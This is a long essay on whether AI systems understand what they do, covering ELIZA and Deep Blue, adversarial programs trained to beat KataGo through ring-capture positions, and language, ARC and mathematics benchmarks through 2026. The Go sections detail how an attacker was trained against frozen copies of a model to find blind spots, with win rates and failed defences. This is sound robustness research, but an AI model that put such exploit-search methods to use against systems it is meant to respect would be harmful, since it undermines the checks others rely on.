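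Even a chess champion, who is an excellent judge of how good a move is, can misjudge what produced it. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn, which Kasparov described in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* as "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had assumed that a computer would not give up a pawn without a forced way to win it back. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find one. According to Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, another move that suggested humanlike ingenuity to Kasparov may have been the result of a glitch.

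People sometimes use mental words for a machine for convenience, without falling for the ELIZA effect. Charles Babbage described part of his calculating engine this way in the nineteenth century, and said he meant only mechanical action. During the match with Lee, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well and had realized its mistake late, then explained that he meant only the output of the value network.

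The evidence from ELIZA's users is also less clear than Weizenbaum suggested. His daughter Miriam objected to his story about the secretary who wanted to talk to the program in private. She thought the secretary may have needed an outlet for her feelings, and that the story did not show she was stupid. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, argues that long conversations with ELIZA usually turn into a kind of play, in which users know they are talking to a program and go along with it.

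More recent experiments suggest why conversation is so persuasive. In studies of a modern chatbot, 3,500 people in ten countries judged how humanlike it was by things like the flow of the conversation and the speed of its replies, more than by abstract qualities such as sentience. A system can improve its flow and speed without understanding the subject any better.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who watched people use ELIZA, found that some users tried to work out the program's structure to trick it and expose it as a mere machine. Many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse it. She thought they wanted to keep up the illusion that it could respond to them. The first group would have seen mostly failures and the second mostly successes from the same program.

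## Experiments in which top Go programs lose to weak opponents

People who play against a strong Go program usually try to play good Go, so they seldom lead it into positions that good play would avoid. Like the ELIZA users who kept to questions the chatbot could handle, they mostly see the program at its best. In 2022 a group of researchers instead trained a second program only to make a top Go program lose. Their results bear on the narrow question of whether a program that beats human champions understands what it means for a group of stones to be surrounded.

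In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. When two groups have trapped each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more of them usually survives. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty areas, called eyes, because the opponent can never fill both.

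### The attack on KataGo

The researchers chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. David Wu released it in 2019. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with tree search, but it learned by playing against itself. Even a champion now needs a head start to compete with it. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone handicap.

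In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained their attacker against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker had access to the moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but not to the network's internal settings, and it could play only legal moves. It started with a random network and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched it to a stronger version or one that searched further.

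The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass at a moment when the computer rules in use put the attacker ahead, then passing too, which ended the game. When Wang and his team forbade KataGo to pass too early, the attacker lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. The trick is weak evidence about whether KataGo understands surrounded groups, because it depended on a scoring convention. Human players would normally have removed the attacker's stray stones, agreeing that they were as good as captured.

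A new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. In the games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker forms a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them, and the attacker eventually captures it by filling its last liberty. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

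This attacker won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won 1,007 out of 1,052, or 95.7%, when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. At ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games, though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

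The attacker is a poor player by ordinary standards. *Human games* records that Tony Wang, a team member and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. So a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices. Ratings can't represent a circle like this. Without further training, the attacker also won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, another program stronger than any human. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the researchers calculated that a player with that record against the world's top-ranked human would be rated among the world's top 250.

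Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones, a head start that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, another top program, and other people have since used the method against several more.

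People carry out the attack differently from the program that discovered it. An experienced player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* noticed that the attacking program often blunders even after reaching a winning position, apparently because KataGo is unlikely to punish those mistakes. The program had learned what works against KataGo, but human attackers, who usually close off every escape once they are winning, seem to understand why the attack works.

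### Why rings cause trouble

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, so at most steps of its calculation each point on the board received information only from nearby points. To count the liberties of a large group, such a network could pass running totals from stone to stone. In a line of stones with eight liberties, a total that starts at one end reaches eight at the other end and stops. If the line closes into a ring, there is no end, so the total can go around again and reach 16, then 24. The ring then appears to have far more liberties than it does, so it looks safe.

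Programmers make a similar mistake when they forget to have a program mark the places it has already visited, so that it works on branching structures but fails on loops. Avoiding the mistake takes extra memory, and Wu thought KataGo's training had put little pressure on it to learn the more complicated method. He guessed that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional play they are rare enough to be reported as news in the Go world.

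Wu had some evidence for this. When he edited positions to break the ring, KataGo stopped misjudging them, even if the group inside was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues found a related pattern inside the network when they compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activity was fairly similar up to its 25th layer, but a few channels differed strongly at the 26th. Training KataGo on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. However, nobody has shown that these channels count liberties, and Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general idea.

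### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three ways to remove the weakness. The first was Wu's method. Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions that already contain rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the improved program. But when Wang's team resumed the attacker's training against improved versions, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 search steps. Tseng's team then attacked later versions, which had more than twice as much training on rings. Their retrained attacker won up to 92% of its games, and retraining it took 8% as much computing as the defence.

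For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, trained against that final version, won up to 90% of its games. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions used less than 5% of the defender's computing and won 81% of its games at 512 search steps. It won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection.

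For the third defence, Tseng's team tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. They built a Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch on its own games until it reached the level of top human players.

| Defence | Original attacker's win rate | Retrained attacker's win rate at 65,536 search steps |
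|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent at most | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The original attacker, which was tuned to KataGo, won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer, but it did about as badly against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which are convolutional. Its low win rate against the transformer therefore does not show that the transformer's design protected it.

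The transformer's defeat is evidence against convolution as a cause, but not against the other part of Wu's explanation, that rings are rare in training. The writer Gwern, who had also suspected convolution, accepted in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that this looked wrong. Tseng's team now suspects self-play. A program that trains only against itself may never have to learn about a situation that both sides misjudge.

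A design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker. This matters because KataGo had also done well against the old attacker until that attacker was trained further.

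Tseng and colleagues conclude that, even after training on many examples, the best Go programs fail to represent the ring, a shape that amateurs learn easily. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because a network could represent rings and still misjudge some of them. Their games show more directly that what the programs learn about some rings carries over poorly to others. The successful attacks differed in the size of the ring, its position and the stones inside it. People find these differences slight and can defend against all the attacks about equally well.

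In an interview published in March 2026, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network truly reliable in positions of this kind. The KataGo project released new transformer-based networks a few months later. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that uses the new networks, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but does not mention rings. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against these networks.

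### Three interpretations

Perhaps KataGo lacks the concept of a surrounded group altogether. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared such concepts to theorems. If one group in a race has 23 liberties and the other has 22, a person can use a general rule to tell which wins, without imagining the next 22 moves. Go programs may have no such rules and may only be "good at faking it, most of the time". If so, training on ring positions should help with those positions and similar ones, but a new attacker should keep finding rings that still work, which is roughly what happened in the nine rounds. However, ordinary races also come in an enormous number of forms, and KataGo judges them well enough to beat professionals, so it would be strange to say that it has no concept of what is going on in them.

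KataGo might instead have most of the concept but also a local fault, similar to a visual illusion. People see two equal lines as unequal when arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, but nobody concludes that they don't understand length. Wu's broken rings support this comparison, because the error depends on one feature. Rings can also fool people. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring has two eyes that look false but keep it alive, and Wu says players often get this wrong at first.

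If the fault is local, training that corrects KataGo's judgement of some rings should also help with the rest, but so far it has helped only partly. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained this by listing about ten things that can vary in a ring fight, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and whether the group inside is alive. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of fight. KataGo may have a separate fault in many of them, and an attacker needs only one. The comparison with illusions also fails, because someone who measures the lines stops believing that they are unequal. KataGo's closest equivalent to measuring is search, and it still lost most of its games with ten million steps of search.

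"Understanding Go" may also be several separate abilities, such as judging the whole board, reading a fight and applying a rule about liberties, which people tend to learn together and programs do not. If so, training against one weakness should leave others untouched. Tseng and colleagues did find an unrelated weakness in a version of KataGo that had trained on rings. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot take one back, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. Their attacker won 91% of its games this way at 512 search steps. Wu found that changing this rule, which almost never matters in ordinary games, did not change the network's predictions in these positions. More search fixes this weakness more easily than the one involving rings.

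The last interpretation can fit almost any result, since its supporters can attribute each new failure to another separate ability. It is useful only if they say in advance which abilities are separate. The evidence fits a more specific description that borrows from all three interpretations. If handling new cases is the test, KataGo understands most surrounded groups well and some ring-shaped ones badly. A person who knows that a group dies when it loses its last liberty can apply that rule to a ring after a short explanation. KataGo seems to have learned something other than this rule that agrees with it in nearly every game.

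This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the attacker practised against copies of KataGo that could not learn from their defeats, and nobody has tested a human champion in that way. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compared the attack to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times. A champion who forgot every game might also have a weakness that a novice could exploit. The training on rings is better evidence of a difference, because KataGo could learn from it but needed far more examples than people do and still learned less.

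### Whether this gap differs from earlier ones

Many Go programs used to misread ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board, and a complicated opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. After targeted fixes, people can no longer use either to beat KataGo consistently. In 2023 a commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* called the ring attack "a curiosity at best" and said new training would almost certainly solve it too. This was the God of the gaps objection applied to Go. By 2026 KataGo judged most of the old positions correctly, but training had not removed the weakness.

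Before the original project began, about half of the people who commented on Adam Gleave's plan thought he was very unlikely to find such a weakness, and the other half thought it obvious that one existed. Gleave, who managed the project, later wished he had surveyed them.

Whether the gap has closed depends on the test. It closed against the original attacker in May 2023, when that attacker won none of 50 games, and remained open only against attackers that could keep learning. People usually declare a gap closed after a machine passes a fixed set of questions or beats opponents who are playing normally. Some of those gaps might reopen if someone trained a program to look for exceptions.

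The Go results are much stronger evidence than a critic's hand-picked mistakes, because the researchers reported how often each attack succeeded and variants of the same attack worked on programs built by different teams. A sceptic can reasonably cite them to show that excellent performance may conceal a gap in a program's understanding of a basic concept.

These experiments don't show that the gap is permanent. KataGo devotes less than 1% of its practice games to rings, partly to preserve its strength in normal play, and it depends on computing time that volunteers donate. Wang and colleagues found that attacking the improved program took more computing, and thought that much more training of this kind might make attacks impractical. The variety of attacks used in training may matter as much as the amount of training. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding the attacks took 18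 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a way to find attacks with less computing would let a program practise against many more kinds.

The weakness was also a poor guide to progress elsewhere in AI. One reader of the 2023 results took them as a sign that an AI winter, a long period of slow progress and low investment, was coming. Over the next three years AI advanced faster than before, even though Go programs still had trouble with rings.

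## Language and mathematics tests that machines failed and later passed

Extra training removed only part of the Go programs' weakness with rings, but machines now pass most of the best-known tests of language and mathematics that they once failed. Someone said in print that a task needed common sense or understanding, and some years later a machine did it. How much this counts against the sceptics depends on how the machine managed to pass, because developers can train a system for a particular test without making it much better at anything else.

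### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a language test that he hoped no program could pass by trickery. It uses pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The program has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy in one sentence and to the suitcase in the other. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, an AI researcher who had published an early example in the 1970s.

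Changing one word reverses the answer, so a program that relies on grammar or word order will pick the same noun both times and get only one right. Counting which words occur together shouldn't help much either, because people call both trophies and suitcases big or small. Levesque and his colleagues also tried to leave out any pair that a web search could settle. Answering both versions of the trophy and suitcase question therefore seemed to require knowing that an object has to be smaller than its container.

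The best program in a 2016 Winograd schema competition got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 several systems had scored above 90%, but researchers had trained them further on large numbers of similar problems. GPT-3 scored nearly 90% in 2020 without this extra training. OpenAI found that 132 of the schemas were in GPT-3's training text, though leaving out the affected questions lowered the score only slightly.

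Davis, Marcus and three colleagues conceded the point in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, their history of the test. Levesque was probably right that counts of neighbouring words would not be enough to pass it. But language models learn far longer and more complicated patterns, and some of these may amount to knowing how objects fit into containers, though a high score can't show whether they do.

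### Conversation and professional exams

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning.

The San Diego experiment of March 2025 also used five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, above the 30% that Turing's forecast required, so the forecast had come true about twenty-five years late. But the researchers had told the model to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Without those instructions, judges took it for the human 36% of the time. That still satisfies Turing's forecast, but ELIZA scored 23% in the same experiment. The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without teaching it anything about the world, so the judges were probably responding largely to style.

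According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4.5's success barely made the news. The article also mentions that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers. The researcher Eric Martínez pointed out that this ranking compared GPT-4 with a group that included many people who had already failed the exam. Against a more typical group, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays.

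That was still a pass, but a pass may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Melanie Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that exams for humans are designed for candidates who haven't memorized large portions of the internet. She argues that a test that predicts people's later performance may not predict a model's.

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025, and the organizers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer. The University of Sydney (2026) reports first scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for OpenAI's o1. Choosing questions this way made low scores inevitable. Later scores on the same questions also have the flaw Davis found in Alexander's retest, because they can reveal improvement much more easily than decline.

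### The lists of common-sense failures

The GPT-3 examples that Alexander retested were a small part of those in Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which gives the results of 157 tests from August 2020. A colleague ran the tests because OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access. The tests used about 80 different examples, most of them at two settings. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 tests, failed in 70 and gave a flawed answer in 16.

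These figures are a poor guide to how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use, because Marcus and Davis designed the examples to be difficult. They also tried the examples on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, dropped the ones it handled reasonably, and kept no record of those they dropped.

In June 2022, Davis and Marcus ran 80 examples through a newer version of GPT-3. They report 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few tests.

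They marked strictly. When a diner had no spoon for her soup, the model suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, a fork or a straw, and they failed it because of the fork. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. One prompt described an astronaut on the Moon looking toward the Earth during a solar eclipse. She should see the Moon's shadow on the Earth, but the model described a black disk where the sun should be. Another prompt described six frogs on a log, of which two leave before three more join. The 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five.

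In March 2023 a reader of Alexander's post gave GPT-4 all fifteen questions in it, nine from the GPT-2 list and six from the GPT-3 list, and GPT-4 answered them all correctly.

| Model | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 157 tests by Marcus and Davis | 71 |
| Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | 80 examples from those tests | 40 |
| Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | Alexander's 15 past failures | 9½ to 11½ |
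| GPT-4, March 2023 | The same 15 | 15 |

GPT-4's perfect score is for Alexander's selected fifteen, so it doesn't show how many of the 80 GPT-4 would have got right.

Some published failures were already out of date when they appeared. In early 2025 Marcus reported that ChatGPT had left several states out of a table meant to list all fifty. He had used the free version, which ran on a model from May 2024. Another user put the same questions to o1, which OpenAI was already selling for $20 a month, and it made none of the same mistakes.

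### Whether scale would remove the errors

Alexander had predicted in *My Bet* that the next image model would be a lot bigger, "otherwise basically no different", and free of the current errors. The psychologist Steven Pinker discussed this kind of prediction in a June 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was more open to the idea that scaling would keep working.

Pinker separated the engineering question of how to build better AI from the scientific question of whether people think the way GPT-3 does. He doubted that each larger model would avoid the last one's blunders, because he thought huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. The blunders were only one piece of his evidence on the scientific question. Another was that GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech,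 while children speak fairly well after three years. Even if larger models stopped making the mistakes, he argued, this would not show that human language works the way the models do.

Pinker's doubt about the blunders held up poorly, at least for the fifteen questions that GPT-4 answered correctly. His point about children is unaffected, because a model can answer every question correctly and still need far more text than a child does. But that point is about how people and models learn, and someone who learns slowly may still understand.

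The optimists' prediction was not quite right either. Size has helped, but the models that passed the tests on the later lists were not simply larger copies of GPT-3. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. One such technique is to let the model work through intermediate steps before it answers.

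### Published questions and leaked answers

Readers of the GPT-4 retest suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's famous examples. One reader doubted that this would have helped, since the published posts contained the wrong answers. This is only partly right, because Alexander's post also included correct answers from the newer GPT-3. Another reader reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is better evidence, though from a very small sample.

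Test questions that leak into training data inflate some scores. Mitchell describes a programming benchmark on which GPT-4 did very well on questions published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. When GPT-4 came out, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what it had trained the model on, so nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. The complaint is fair even if no one cheated, because outsiders who don't know what a model was trained on can't tell which questions are new to it.

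Examiners can keep answers out of a model's training data by writing the questions after training ends or by keeping them secret. The surest way is to ask a question that nobody has answered yet, which mathematicians can do.

### The ARC puzzles

The ARC tests use unfamiliar problems and keep some of them secret. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, keeps some of the games hidden so that developers can't have a system memorize them.

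When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored below 1%. In *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, Harvey (2026) compared playing its games to figuring out a new app by poking at it. "Turns out AI can't do that. At all," he wrote. That spring, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported on an analysis of 160 games that traced the low scores of two newer models to recurring reasoning errors.

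By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0% | An OpenAI model, late 2024: about 80% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Best competition entry, 2025: 24% | Best competition entry, 2026: 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Leading models, March: under 1% | Best models, December: 81% in the standard setup, 100% with retained reasoning |

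The two setups differ in what the model can retain. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when it retained its reasoning.

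Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% score to the harness, the software around the model. That seems too strong, because the software OpenAI used supplies memory but no knowledge of the games, and human players could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Too little memory is therefore an auxiliary factor here.

The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms, and it changes their ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with retained reasoning but 70.3% without it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

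GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for years that AI needed explicit symbolic models of the world. He also said the key question was how robust the ability was. He may deserve some credit for identifying what earlier systems lacked. But if Astra learned to build such models through training, that would be evidence against the view that neural networks could not learn to do so. OpenAI had not published enough about how the system works to show whether it did.

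### Mathematics in 2026

In the *Nature* exchange early in the year, Quattrociocchi and his colleagues played down AI's mathematical results as mostly recombinations of known techniques, but AI solved much harder problems soon afterwards.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about points in a plane. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with one-unit spacing, for example, have twelve such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than this allows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

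By July someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which involve only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can check it by calculating the determinant and showing that two different points end up in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this is extremely quick to do and that brute force was very unlikely to have found the counterexample.

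On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million. A standard formula overestimates this by about 130, and the hypothesis implies that the error at that point is less than 550. It implies a similar limit for every larger number.

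Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

It matters that the problem was chosen in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as observing that after earlier results one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign, and a week before the result, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

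Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He argued that if AGI had arrived, no human mathematician would have been needed. Alpöge's guidance is a good reason not to credit Claude with the whole proof, although Alpöge also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The guidance is a weaker reason to deny that Claude has human-level ability, since almost no human mathematician could have proved the hypothesis alone either.

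Most human proofs also recombine existing ideas, so the recombination objection distinguishes machines from people only if it means that models stay close to existing arguments. That is hard to reconcile with their solving problems that had resisted experts for generations. Mathematicians may still find that the Riemann proof contains no new idea. Two days after its release, Marcus pointed out that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it.

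Mathematicians have said more about whether people can understand the proof than about whether Claude does. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that many doubt the usefulness of proofs they can't read. An unreadable proof could still have an author who understands it. The checking software provides no evidence of whether Claude understands the proof, because it confirms each step mechanically and would accept a correct proof from any source.

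The proof's length is only indirect evidence that Claude did not grasp which steps mattered. Someone who understands why a theorem is true can usually leave out what is irrelevant, and Alpöge guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary. But he also said that he had let it grow partly as a joke, and a 76,000-line version appeared five days later. Testing Claude for the abilities on Hills's list would give more direct evidence. Mathematicians could ask it to explain the central idea briefly, or to say where the argument would fail if they changed one of its assumptions.

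### Targeted training and general improvement

Machines passed some of these tests because people worked on those tests specifically. The systems that beat the Winograd schemas in 2019 had been trained on similar problems. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an extreme case, a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles. It beat many large language models on ARC-AGI-1 but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

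*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a stronger contest system built around an existing language model. The system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Separate agents wrote and tested programs for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and in the ARC-AGI-3 games they kept files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary design and training choices. The underlying model supplied general abilities, but a person worked out how to apply them to these tests.

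Success of this kind disproves any claim that machines will never do the task. If a narrow system can pass, the task is also a poor test of general ability. Success at the task gives little reason to think that the system can do anything else.

Other gaps closed as a by-product of general improvement. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI set out to teach GPT-4 about cookies on plates or tables in doorways. If nobody did, its correct answers suggest that it had also improved on many similar questions that no critic had published. This is better evidence of understanding than a targeted fix would be, because understanding includes coping with new cases. It also supports the argument from the record, because a method that closes gaps nobody targeted will probably close more.

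The mathematical results fall in between. AI companies train their models hard on mathematics because computers can check the answers, so they were certainly targeting the subject. But they couldn't train a model on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before one existed. The success is therefore strong evidence that the ability extends to new mathematical problems, but weaker evidence about subjects where computers can't check the answers.

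### What has not closed

Researchers call a system's capability jagged when it excels at some hard tasks and fails at some that people find easy. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems still had trouble counting objects in a picture, solving spatial problems, and recovering from simple mistakes in long tasks. The last of these already looks outdated, since the strongest systems now complete day-long software projects. The other two need retesting on current models.

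Mitchell's June essay describes models that answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another, or confidently summarize books that don't exist. Its example of a distracting detail is a problem about how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, with five of Sunday's smaller than average. Researchers at Apple had found that such irrelevant details made models do much worse. A reader gave the problem to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which included the small kiwis and correctly answered 190. One correct answer can't refute a finding about averages over many problems, but this example is no longer evidence against that model.

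Some mistakes have persisted across several model versions. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026) reports how various systems answered when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 51 runs, 11 answers passed, 21 failed and the rest fell in between. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, recommended walking in exactly the same words. That looks more like a stock reply carried over between versions than four separate attempts to work out the answer. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so the result doesn't cover its latest systems.

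The gap between machines and people has narrowed on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in late 2025. People scored 83.7%, but that figure is rough because only nine took the test. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were still finding faults in the model just after it scored 100% on another test, ARC-AGI-3.

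The most useful tests still open are tasks that a sceptic wrote down in advance. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that AI would not do certain things by 2029. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) list among these tasks cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The Next Web (2022) quotes his rule that he would lose if AI managed at least three.

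At the end of 2024, Marcus made another bet, with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, on ten tasks. They include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and, again, translating proofs. In September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

At least two of Marcus's tasks now look close to completion. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come near to the task about games, but the ARC games are small puzzles, and Marcus's task covers almost any video game. The Riemann proof shows that Claude can help produce enormous proofs in a form that a computer can check, but Marcus asked for a system that can translate any proof it is given into that form. Both tasks require success across a range of cases, so a single impressive result can't complete either.

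## When a failed test shows a missing ability

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may be unable to work out what the trip is for. Or it may have that ability but fail because of an auxiliary factor, such as a confusing question or too little room to reason. Sceptics tend to overlook such factors, and believers can suggest one after every failure, so both sides need a way to tell a real obstacle from an excuse. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had the same problem.

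### Infants, chimpanzees and image classifiers

Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. They also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists test them in a way that requires only looking. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes puppet shows in which an object either rests on a surface or floats unsupported. Infants look longer at the floating object, as if surprised, which suggests that they know about gravity.

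The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction between competence and performance to explain adults' mistakes. English speakers know how relative clauses work, but most can't follow "The rat that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped". Linguists attribute this to limited memory. Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines rarely make this kind of allowance for the machines.

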